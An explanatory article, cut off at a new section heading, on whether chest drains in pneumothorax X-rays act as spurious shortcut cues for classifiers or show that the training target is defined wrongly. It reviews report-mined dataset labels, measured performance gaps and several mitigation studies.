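# Are treatment artifacts in medical images spurious cues or signs of a wrongly defined target?

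## Why do so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a chest drain?

A treatment artifact is a visible mark of treatment in a medical image, such as a drain, an implant or a surgeon's ink on the skin. A program trained to recognise a disease can learn to recognise the treatment instead. The standard example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays that researchers use to train pneumothorax detectors also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The drain appears so often partly because of hospital routine and partly because of how large datasets were labelled.

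### Pneumothorax and the drain

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse partly or wholly. It can follow an injury, a lung disease or a medical procedure such as a biopsy, or it can have no apparent cause. Severity varies widely, according to StatPearls' *Acute Pneumothorax Evaluation and Treatment* (2025), a reference text for clinicians. Some patients feel nothing, and a doctor finds the air on an image taken for another reason. In tension pneumothorax, the most severe form, air enters the space and cannot get out. The pressure pushes the heart and its large veins aside, less blood returns to the heart, and the patient can die quickly. Doctors are supposed to recognise this form at the bedside and treat it without waiting for an X-ray.

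For most other cases the X-ray is the main test. The edge of the lung appears as a thin line, the pleural line, and beyond it is a dark band without the fine markings of lung tissue, usually at the top of the chest if the patient is upright (FPnotebook, an online handbook for family doctors). This can be hard to see, and skin folds, clothing and tubing can all produce a similar line (Medscape, *Pneumothorax Imaging*). Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, cite studies in which radiologists caught 83% to 86% of cases on average. They also cite a study of intensive care patients in which an initial misdiagnosis was associated with longer stays and a higher risk of tension pneumothorax. Cases in that study were more likely to be missed if they arose outside peak staffing hours. These problems explain the interest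 in software that could move a suspicious image to the top of the radiologist's queue.

A chest drain is a tube through the chest wall, usually connected to an underwater seal that lets air out but not back in, so that the lung can expand again. Not every pneumothorax is treated with one. According to *Chest Tube Placement and Management* (2023), a guideline for surgeons at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, 80% to 90% of stable patients with a small pneumothorax need no drain. *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* describes how British guidance has moved towards treating by symptoms rather than size, at least for patients without known lung disease. Many drains are placed for other reasons, such as to remove fluid, blood or pus, or after chest surgery. In *Do X-rays after chest tube removal change patient management?* (2017), an American study of children, only 49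 of 162 tubes were placed for a pneumothorax.

Patients with a chest drain are X-rayed repeatedly, so each can contribute several images that show the drain. Asciak, Bedawi and colleagues, in *British Thoracic Society Clinical Statement on pleural procedures*, advise an X-ray within a few hours of insertion to check the tube's position. The UAMS guideline asks for one every day while the tube stays in, a further X-ray three hours after suction stops, and another within three hours of removal. Diaz, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Are Chest Radiographs Routinely Indicated After Chest Tubes Placed for Non-Surgical Reasons*, found that drains stayed in for an average of 5.1 days among 200 adults. On a schedule like this, a patient with a five-day drain would contribute one image of an untreated pneumothorax and then six or seven with a drain. Practice varies, however. *Are Routine Chest X-rays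 Necessary following Thoracic Surgery?* describes some surgical units that take an X-ray every day until the drain is out and others that wait for symptoms.

The lung changes over those days while the drain stays in place. Doctors remove a drain once the lung has fully expanded and the air leak has stopped. *Clamping of chest drain before removal in spontaneous pneumothorax* sets out the options at that point. The last images before removal will therefore often show a drain beside a lung that looks normal. Air can also remain after the drain is removed. In the study by Diaz and colleagues, 53 of the 200 patients still had some air on the X-ray taken after removal, and only three of them needed a new drain.

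### From reports to labels

A classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for how likely the image is to belong to a class, here "pneumothorax". Developers train it on images already labelled yes or no for that class, adjusting it until its scores fit the labels. The target is whatever the classifier is trained and tested on predicting. In practice, the labels determine the target, even if the developers intended something else.

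Training a model takes many labelled images, and radiologists' time is expensive. But hospitals already have a written report for almost every X-ray, and three datasets that researchers use heavily for pneumothorax draw on hospital archives.

ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. It grew out of a slightly smaller collection that Wang, Peng and colleagues built by text mining (*ChestX-ray8*, 2017). Two language tools searched each report for disease terms, and hand-written grammar rules then discarded mentions that were negated ("clear of pneumothorax") or uncertain. The remaining mentions became the image's labels. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,435 reports from another collection that people had annotated by hand. For pneumothorax, 90% of the labels it assigned were right, and it found 82% of the cases. However,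 only 22 of those reports were annotated as having a pneumothorax, and nobody checked the labels against the X-rays themselves.

The CheXpert dataset, from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) applied a similar rule-based labeller to the summary section of each report. A finding is labelled positive if that section mentions it at least once without a rule marking the mention as negated or uncertain. Chest drains have no label of their own and fall under "Support Devices", a broad category that applies to 56.4% of the training studies.

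SIIM-ACR is the dataset of a 2019 competition run by two American imaging societies. Its images come from ChestX-ray14, but radiologists reviewed them again and marked the pneumothorax on each image where they saw one. According to Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, this relabelling, by Filice and colleagues, involved six board-certified radiologists. The new labels are therefore closer than the original ones to what is visible, but the drains are still in the images.

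For the patient with the five-day drain, the first report might read "large right pneumothorax", the next "right pneumothorax decreased, chest tube in position", and a later one "tiny residual pneumothorax". A radiologist writes these lines to tell a colleague how the patient is getting on, and the colleague knows about the tube. Text mining removes that context and labels all three images "pneumothorax", whether the case is new, treated or resolving.

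Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, was the first to examine closely how this affected the labels. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), he looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images from each class and judged whether each one fitted its label, giving the label the benefit of the doubt. In most classes the labels were less accurate than the original documentation had suggested. For pneumothorax, 90% were correct, the same figure that Wang and colleagues had reported. But 80% of the positive images contained a drain, often with no other sign of pneumothorax, and among the images without a drain only 60% of the labels were correct.

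If 40 of the 50 images had a drain, then 6 of the 10 without one were labelled correctly, and 39 of the 40 with one must have been for the total to reach 45 correct labels. Yet many images with drains showed no collapsed lung, so the 90% figure seems to depend on accepting the drain itself as evidence of a pneumothorax. The 60% figure is rough because it comes from about ten images. Oakden-Rayner grants that a patient with a chest drain technically "has a pneumothorax", but doubts that a model could learn much from such labels except what chest drains look like.

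A radiologist may also write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about, so even perfect text mining would miss some of what an image shows. Repeat imaging also makes ChestX-ray14 less varied. By Oakden-Rayner's count, 7% of its patients have more than ten X-rays each and supply 45% of the images. A later thesis, Oakden-Rayner's *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), points out that CheXpert and another large collection, MIMIC-CXR, rest on the same assumption that the report reflects the image. If the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, a model that has learned the flaws in those labels will score well. CheXpert partly avoids this problem because radiologists labelled its small validation and test sets from the images.

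### How a drain can earn a good score

Models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC measures only ranking, it does not depend on prevalence, the share of images that are positive. The prevalence of pneumothorax is about 4.7% in ChestX-ray14 and 9.2% in the CheXpert training set.

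When pneumothorax is rarer, a larger share of the alarms that staff must answer is false. One of Taylor and colleagues' models caught 80% of moderate and large pneumothoraces and wrongly flagged 3% of the other images. About 9% of their test images were positive, and 71% of the alarms were right. With the same error rates in a hospital where 1% of images are positive, only about 21% of alarms would be right.

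Shortcut learning is when a model relies on a feature that happens to predict the label, rather than on the evidence its developers intended it to use. In an invented example, 80% of positive images and 5% of negative images contain a drain, and a "pneumothorax classifier" detects only drains. In 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of positive-negative pairs, only the positive image has a drain, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 23% of pairs, both images have a drain or neither does, and these ties count as half. The AUC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875, which many readers would take for a decent pneumothorax model. If the same model is tested only on positives without a drain, against the same negatives, its AUC is 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

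Drains are also easier to spot than pleural lines. In work by Cheplygina and colleagues, two team members with no medical training marked drains in about 3,500 ChestX-ray14 images after studying guidelines. A detector trained on their marks reached an AUC of around 0.9 when tested against a radiologist's marks. People building these systems also knew that a model might simply treat the drain as a stand-in for pneumothorax. Mainly to prevent this, Taylor and colleagues counted images with only a trace of air as negative, which put more negative images with a drain into the training set.

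### The four combinations

A pneumothorax and a chest drain can each be present or absent, so the images fall into four groups, each defined by the label (pneumothorax) and the cue (drain) together.

| Group | How such an image comes about | Fits the training correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | Treatment has started and air remains | Yes (aligned) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | Nobody has found it yet, or doctors have chosen to watch it, or air remains after removal | No (misaligned) |
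| No pneumothorax, drain | The lung has expanded again, or the drain is there for fluid, blood or surgery | No (misaligned) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | Most chest X-rays | Yes (aligned) |

A model that relies on the drain will tend to do well on X-rays where the drain and pneumothorax are both present or both absent. It will miss pneumothoraces without a drain and raise false alarms over drains without a pneumothorax.

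Real images don't fit neatly into the table's rows. An image of a drain beside a fully expanded lung belongs in the third row if a radiologist labels it by the visible air, but in the first if the label comes from a report that still mentions the pneumothorax. The second row mixes patients who need urgent attention with patients whose doctors know about the air and have decided to leave it alone. Most datasets can't be sorted this way as released. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, for example, have no separate drain label, so researchers have had to add drain annotations afterwards. RSNA's *Curation of the CANDID-PTX Dataset with Free-Text Reports* describes a New Zealand collection that marks pneumothoraces and chest tubes separately from the start.

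### Two readings of the problem

On one reading, the drain is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but a model should not rely on it. Finding pneumothorax in an image is a sensible task, but the model does it the wrong way. The remedy is to remove the drain's influence so that the score depends on the lung.

The other interpretation is that the target is wrongly defined. Clinicians need to find untreated pneumothoraces, so a label that combines treated and untreated cases is the wrong training target. If the target separated them, a chest drain would be useful for telling them apart. On this view, the first step would be to change the labels.

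## How strongly do pneumothorax classifiers depend on the drain?

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reported the first measurements. The team used a public copy of CheXNet, a classifier that Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained on ChestX-ray14 in 2017. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the team could score treated and untreated cases separately.

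The overall AUC was 0.87, close to what CheXNet's developers had reported. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. By the team's count, 80% of the positive test images had a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whose doctors had already acted. (At exactly 80% the two AUCs would average to 0.91 if the negatives were the same, so the true share was probably nearer 60%.)

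Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, which occurs when a class contains unlabelled subsets and the average score conceals poor performance on some of them. The same paper gives another example, a hip fracture model that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

The team also tried to find the drain problem without a radiologist. They grouped the positive test images by the model's internal features, using a standard clustering method that had no information about drains. A drain was present in 84% of the images in the cluster where the model made few errors, compared with 17% in the cluster where it made many. Someone would still have to look at the images to work out what separated the clusters.

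### How much of the gap comes from bad labels?

The 0.17 gap may overstate the model's reliance on the drain, because only about 60% of the undrained positives had correct labels in Oakden-Rayner's earlier check. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.94 on real pneumothoraces, with or without a drain, and ranks the mislabelled images like any other negative. Its AUC on the undrained group would be 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76, almost exactly what the team observed.

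That calculation is rough, because the 60% comes from very few images and a mislabelled image probably looks more suspicious than the average negative. But it means the 2019 AUCs alone can't establish that the classifiers rely on the drain, which would require better labels.

Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, released better labels for 1,962 ChestX-ray14 test images. Radiologists reviewed the images and settled the correct label for each. The paper's model, from Google, reached an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax on these images. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, reported that the model's sensitivity (the share of pneumothoraces it catches) dropped by 13.2% on images without drains.

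Graf and colleagues compared several models on the same 1,962 images. CheXNet's AUC was 0.914 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.816 for those without. A related model by Sze-To and Wang dropped from 0.858 to 0.787. They report 0.940 overall and 0.890 without drains for the Google model, while IBM's own system, which also detects drains, scored about the same either way. With radiologist-checked labels, CheXNet's gap is therefore about 0.10 rather than 0.17. I think bad labels explain only part of the original gap, but only 39 of the 195 positive images lacked a drain, so each of the scores without drains could easily be off by several hundredths.

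*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with new models trained on CheXpert images, half of them labelled pneumothorax. Two data science students marked drains by eye. Each test set had 300 positives and 300 negatives, and none of the negatives had a drain. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every positive had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On ChestX-ray14, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised both CheXpert scores but narrowed the gap between them only from 0.10 to 0.08.

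### Varying the controls as well

These comparisons vary only the positive images. If almost none of the negative images show a drain, the test will catch few of the false positives that drains cause.

For *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020) at the university hospital in Munich gathered 6,434 supine chest X-rays, 1,652 of which showed a pneumothorax. Annotators recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the image showed a drain. To test the effect of drains in both positives and controls, the team could use all the images in each group, only those with drains, or only those without, which gives nine possible comparisons.

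They tested CheXNet and one other model, both trained on public data with labels taken from reports. Neither model could distinguish pneumothoraces without drains from controls with drains, the hardest comparison in the grid. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues later published CheXNet's results in more detail in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022). The table compares those results with the calculated results of a hypothetical program that detects drains perfectly and nothing else.

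| Pneumothoraces | Controls | CheXNet's AUC, across three size classes | AUC of a perfect drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without drain | With drain | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0 |
| All | All | 0.72 to 0.82 | about 0.80 |
| With drain | Without drain | 0.80 to 0.88 | 1 |

A model that used only the lung would score about the same in every row, but CheXNet's scores differ. A model that detected only drains would rank every drained control above every undrained pneumothorax and score 0 in the top row. CheXNet scored near 0.5 there, which suggests that it had learned something about the lung and that the drains in the controls roughly cancelled it out.

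The middle row is more damaging in practice. About 73% of the one-sided pneumothoraces in this collection had a drain, against 13% of the controls, so a perfect drain detector would reach an AUC of 0.80 without any information about the lung. CheXNet reached 0.765 on the same patients, so it would rank below the drain detector on overall AUC alone.

### Are undrained cases just harder to see?

Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, and large ones are easier to see. A model could therefore perform better on drained cases than on undrained ones even if it did not use the drain as a cue.

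However, pneumothorax size doesn't explain the gap in Munich. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, a follow-up on 3,062 of these X-rays, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) counted 677 one-sided pneumothoraces. The lung edge was less than 1 cm from the chest wall in 203 of the 507 with a drain (40.0%) and in 69 of the 170 without (40.6%). Pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm were slightly more common in the undrained group (32% against 28%). CheXNet also failed on the hardest comparison in the grid at every size. For pneumothoraces over 2 cm, its AUC was 0.55, with a confidence interval that included 0.5.

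Doctors can detect pneumothorax fairly well on X-rays that show no drain. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright emergency department X-rays with no drains or other foreign material, and its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719. Three radiology residents, with their readings combined, reached 0.964, and three residents from other specialties reached 0.837.

Classifiers can also learn to detect undrained pneumothoraces. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) describes two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain. Both systems had an AUC above 0.94. The developers used their own images, so the result isn't directly comparable with CheXNet's, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an undrained pneumothorax is too faint for a classifier to detect.

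### Training on the edge of the lung

In their 2021 Munich study, Rueckel and colleagues mainly tried to fix the problem. Ordinary labels don't include the pneumothorax's location in the image, so the team added outlines that follow the edge of the collapsed lung and the chest wall. Their models had to locate the pneumothorax as well as classify the image.

The study compared two algorithms with similar designs. Algorithm 1 was trained on the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14 with labels from reports, and 47% of its positive images also had outlines. Algorithm 2 was trained on about 75,000 images, some from other hospitals, and all of its positive images had outlines that expert radiologists had checked.

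| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All one-sided pneumothoraces | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

Algorithm 1 had a gap of 0.17 between drained and undrained cases, and it could not distinguish undrained pneumothoraces of any size from drained controls. Having outlines for half the positive cases was evidently not enough to prevent this. Algorithm 2 reduced the gap to 0.06, mostly by improving on undrained cases. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

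Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines and point out that outlines should also protect against cues that nobody has thought of. Their explanation is plausible, but Algorithm 2 also had images from more hospitals, better labels and a small share of training data (3.4%) from the hospital that supplied the test images, any of which could have helped. The smallest pneumothoraces remained a problem, perhaps because many were too small to outline and so never entered the training set.

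### Evidence from 2026

Newer models learn from far more data than CheXNet but still have the same problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models that learn from images and text together all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

Pedersen and colleagues (August 2026) studied one of the six, MedCLIP, by attaching 17 simple classifiers, known as linear probes, at successive depths of its unchanged image network. Each probe learned to predict pneumothorax from the information available at its depth. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on ChestX-ray14 images with drains and 0.812 on those without.

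The small gap of 0.028 probably measures something different from the older results. The team appears to have compared drained positives with drained negatives, and undrained positives with undrained negatives. Every image within a comparison has the same drain status, so the drain can't help the model rank them, and a model that relies heavily on drains could still show a small gap.

The drain labels are also questionable. An automatic detector labeled the negative images and marked 46% of them as containing a drain, compared with 13% of the controls in Munich. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that the detector had marked as drain-free.

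Pedersen and colleagues also measured the probes' confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. It stayed low for all groups through most of the network, then rose from the thirteenth of 16 blocks, most for the positives. They take this late rise as a sign that the model uses the drain, because earlier experiments with artificial cues had shown that small local cues, such as a red square, affect confidence late in a network, while noise spread across the image affects it early. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also small and local, so a model that detected the collapse itself might show the same rise. The clearer finding is that the final probe was overconfident both with and without drains.

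*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how heavily a classifier can depend on the drain when the training data contain no counterexamples. The researchers selected 1,152 CheXpert images so that every image with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no other image did. They trained a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, an existing image model. They then tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst.

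The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 33.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training the same classifier on balanced groups raised this to 56.0%, still barely better than guessing. With 25 patients per group, a single image shifts the accuracy by four points.

Fel and colleagues then tried to repair the classifier without balancing its training data. RAD-DINO represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. Using a separate set of 600 images, with pneumothorax equally common in images with and without a drain, they subtracted the average list for the images without a drain from the average for those with one. This gave them a direction that corresponds to the drain. During training, they penalised the classifier whenever its score depended on movement in that direction, which closed most of the gap to balanced training.

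In another version, a language model identified the cues by examining features inside RAD-DINO and rating how likely each was to mark something other than evidence of pneumothorax. Penalising several directions built from those features worked as well as balanced training, and in some cases better. The language model had picked out drains, but also ECG leads, text printed on the image and the image borders. Patients with drains tend to be sicker and have other equipment attached, so some of the apparent reliance on the drain in all the earlier comparisons may be reliance on other signs of hospital care.

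In the third study from 2026, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues built a system in which clinicians describe the model they want and a coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, develops it. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax classifier that depended less on drains. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector first and using its predictions instead. It then balanced the training images across the four groups, penalised the classifier for retaining information about drains, and made some more general changes to the training.

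Zhao and colleagues measured dependence on the drain with a partial correlation, which indicates how closely the model's output follows the presence of a drain when other factors are held fixed. It fell from 0.53 to 0.07 after the changes. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, compared with the 16% expected if drains made no difference. The share of missed pneumothoraces that the team attributes to the absence of a drain fell from 84% to 32%.

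The improvement carried over to other hospitals. For images without drains, the AUC rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on the public dataset VinDr-CXR and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from Nagoya, Japan. These large gains suggest that the original model had been missing evidence in the lung that it could have learned to use. However, according to the agent's instructions for users, the new model detects 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain but only 55% of those with one at the recommended threshold, and nobody has validated it for patients who already have a drain.

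### Why the measurements don't settle the dispute

The Munich grid is the strongest evidence that ordinary classifiers use the drain, or something correlated with it, because it shows both missed cases and false alarms. In the 2020 Munich collection, a drain was 5.6 times as common among pneumothoraces as among controls. If a model only has to predict the label, the drain is good evidence, and ignoring it would usually reduce accuracy on images from the same source. These results therefore don't show that the classifiers have learned their task badly.

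If the drain is a spurious cue, the AUCs of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one show uneven performance on one task, and performance without a drain needs to improve. If the target should have been untreated pneumothorax, the 0.94 is of little use, and a high score for a treated case is a false alarm even if the model correctly detected the pneumothorax from the lung itself.

Comparing AUCs between the two groups would not show whether a model ranks treated patients ahead of people whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed. A new model could have an AUC of 0.90 in both groups, which would look like a solution if the target is the presence of a pneumothorax, and still put treated patients at the top of the radiologist's queue.

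## What makes a cue spurious, and does a chest drain qualify?

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and they vary together by chance or because of something else. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the beach wouldn't change the tide, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable enough to use for predicting tides.

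A chest drain doesn't fit this definition, because doctors often insert it because of the pneumothorax, so the link between the two is causal. Researchers still call the drain spurious. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe it as non-causal, and Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, contrast it with diagnostic features and compare it to hospital markers and patient positioning. They must be using a different definition from the textbook one.

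### How the drain gets into the image

A pneumothorax can leave its mark on an X-ray by two routes:

- pneumothorax → the lung edge moves away from the chest wall → pleural line in the image
- pneumothorax → a clinician recognises it → the clinician inserts a drain → drain in the image

The drain then lets the air out and shrinks the pneumothorax, so the second route becomes a loop. Dating the events removes the loop, because Monday's pneumothorax leads to Monday's drain, which shrinks Tuesday's pneumothorax. The better a drain works, the less we can infer from its presence about whether any air is still visible.

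De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues (2026) describe a different loop in *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers*. They drew a causal graph of chest X-ray findings for a system that generates synthetic images, and three lung specialists agreed on every arrow. The arrow between pneumothorax and "Support Devices", the CheXpert label that includes drains, runs both ways. A pneumothorax may require a drain, but inserting a central venous catheter, a line into a large vein, can cause a pneumothorax. The team advises users to choose the direction that fits their question. A classifier trained on CheXpert images could therefore be detecting devices that treat a pneumothorax, devices that caused one, or both.

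The simplest causal test would allow a model to use only causes of the disease, which would rule out most diagnostic signs because they are effects. For pneumothorax, the test would exclude the pleural line, which marks the edge of the lung. It would allow rib fractures, which can cause pneumothorax and have an arrow to it in the graph by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures that tests whether a model recognises a dog's breed or just the beach or jungle behind it. They call a correlated feature non-causal if it neither causes the class nor results from it. This definition correctly includes the beach and excludes the pleural line, but it also excludes the drain, because the drain results from the pneumothorax.

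Lynch and colleagues add that relying on such features isn't always harmful, since people use context too. They consider it harmful when the feature alone can make a model predict a dog that isn't in the picture. A classifier makes the same kind of mistake when it reports a pneumothorax because of a drain beside a fully expanded lung. So the drain can cause the same harm even though it falls outside their definition of a non-causal feature.

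The main causal difference between the drain and the pleural line is that the drain depends on a human decision. Air around the lung moves the lung's edge in much the same way in every hospital. Whether a patient gets a drain depends on whether somebody notices the air and on what doctors in that hospital usually do about it.

In an invented example, 5% of the X-rays at each of two hospitals show a pneumothorax, and 5% of the other X-rays show a drain. At Hospital A, 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain. Doctors at Hospital B prefer to watch and wait, so the share there is 40%.

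| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pneumothorax if the image shows a drain | 46% | 30% |
| Chance of pneumothorax if it doesn't | 1.1% | 3.2% |

A model that learned at Hospital A how much weight to give the drain would overestimate the risk at Hospital B for patients with a drain and underestimate it by a factor of about three for those without one, even if the lungs looked the same in both places. This could also happen within one hospital as treatment guidelines change. In an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet, no patient has a drain, so a missing drain is no evidence that the lung is fine.

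Staff choose whether to X-ray a patient upright or lying down, which changes where the air collects, so the pleural line also depends on human decisions, though less than the drain does. A cue that depends on human decisions can still be useful. If the question is whether anyone has treated this pneumothorax, the drain is the most direct evidence in the image. The causal diagram shows why a drain is unreliable evidence of air, but it can't show which question the model should answer.

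### Four tests and two targets

Most machine learning papers on spurious correlations don't use a causal definition. Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers about spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and found 713 with at least one citation and a freely available PDF. They screened a random 200 of these, kept 49, and added 16 often-cited works from the bibliographies. Both read all 65 and noted how each paper justified calling a correlation spurious. They then applied the categories they had found to the other 513 papers, which brought the sample to 287.

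Only 12 of the 287 papers gave a causal justification. The four common ones were:

- **Generalizability:** a model should use correlations that hold on new data.
- **Relevance:** a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task.
- **Harmfulness:** a model should avoid correlations that are socially or ethically harmful.
- **Human-likeness:** a model should use the correlations that a person would use for the same task.

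The table applies these tests to the drain under two targets. The presence target is "a pneumothorax is visible in this image", treated or not. The untreated target is "a pneumothorax is present and no drain has been placed for it". A pass means the drain counts as a legitimate cue. The paper counts add up to more than 287 because a paper could use several justifications.

| Test | Papers | Presence target | Untreated target |
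|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 | Depends on where the model will run | Mostly passes |
| Relevance | 104 | Fails | Passes |
| Harmfulness | 80 | Fails if patients are still untreated | Passes, and ignoring the drain does harm |
| Human-likeness | 53 | Passes as a reason to look closely, fails as a finding | Passes |

The two targets differ most clearly in whether a drain is relevant. A reader who can see the lung clearly can tell whether air is visible without looking for a drain, but has to look for one to tell from the image whether there is an untreated pneumothorax.

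Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely explain what makes a feature relevant and often let the available labels determine this. They discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. The label is "tench", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the person might see the photograph as a souvenir of the catch. Similarly, the label "pneumothorax" on an X-ray with a drain doesn't specify whether treatment is relevant.

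A drain can also mislead a model whose target is untreated pneumothorax. A patient might have a drain on the left for fluid and a new pneumothorax on the right. A model that classified any pneumothorax as treated when a drain was present would miss the new one, and its developers would have replaced one shortcut with another.

Generalizability is harder to judge. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that researchers call correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change. Their formal definition is stricter and requires that the feature not predict the label at all. A drain does predict pneumothorax, at least in hospital archives like the one in Munich. Doctors in many countries treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on them could also do well on archives from new hospitals.

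Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that models that exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". They gave the example of a pneumothorax model in an emergency department, which might miss a collapsed lung because the patient had no chest tube yet.

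Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so this test means little until researchers specify the data they care about. Under the presence target, the drain might pass the test on another hospital's archive but fail it on newly arrived patients. The relationship is steadier under the untreated target because part of it is true by definition. A pneumothorax that already has its own drain counts as negative in any hospital.

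The result of the human-likeness test depends on how the model uses the drain. Radiologists notice drains, check their position and look for remaining air on the same side, but they wouldn't normally report a visible pneumothorax based on the drain alone.

It's also unclear how much a model should work like a person. Bell and Wang note that the aim in medical diagnosis is often to outperform people. A system meant to catch the pneumothoraces that radiologists miss may need to use different evidence from theirs.

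Much of the work that Bell and Wang classify under harmfulness concerns stereotypes and discrimination, but they also include correlations that are harmless in themselves and make a model fail for some groups of people. The chest drain is one of these, because a model that relies on it fails patients whose pneumothorax nobody has found. If the target is untreated pneumothorax, ignoring the drain causes the harm, because treated patients would then crowd the radiologist's queue.

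### One tube in two exam questions

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the question, so a fixed list of spurious features isn't enough. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) judge each case separately. They audited 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions with images, from six collections, to find those that a model could answer without reading the image as intended. They define a shortcut as a signal that is irrelevant to the skill under test but still lets a model beat chance. No type of feature is automatically a shortcut under this definition, and they point out that a chest tube may be the finding a question asks about.

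Two invented questions about the same X-ray show the difference. The first asks which device is visible, and the answer is a chest drain. The second asks for the diagnosis and offers pneumothorax, asthma, heart failure and bronchitis. Of these, only pneumothorax is a usual reason for a chest drain, so a student who couldn't recognise a pleural line could still pick it.

The second question could be fixed without changing the image, by making the wrong answers other conditions that doctors treat with a drain, such as blood or pus around the lung. The tube would then no longer reveal the answer. The audit's instructions follow the same reasoning, that a device usually becomes a shortcut because the wrong options aren't chosen to control for it.

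The audit examined 1,347 candidate cases with tubes, implants or other traces of treatment. It found no shortcut in 1,290 of them, a borderline one in 48 and a confirmed one in 9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the confirmed cases from their new benchmark of 1,000 questions. They edited arrows and circles out of some other images but chose not to edit out devices, because erasing a device can alter the medical content or leave new artifacts.

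Erasing the drain from an X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax doesn't undo its effect on the lung. The edited image would show a partly re-expanded lung with no visible reason for the improvement, so it would differ from an X-ray of the same patient before treatment.

The low count of 9 probably doesn't carry over to datasets like ChestX-ray14. A language model sorted the cases, and clinicians didn't check them all. More importantly, people write exam questions one at a time and can choose an image and answers that fit together. In ChestX-ray14, the same yes-or-no question about pneumothorax applies to every image, and nobody selected the negative images to stop the drain from predicting the answer.

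### A hospital's marker and a surgeon's ink

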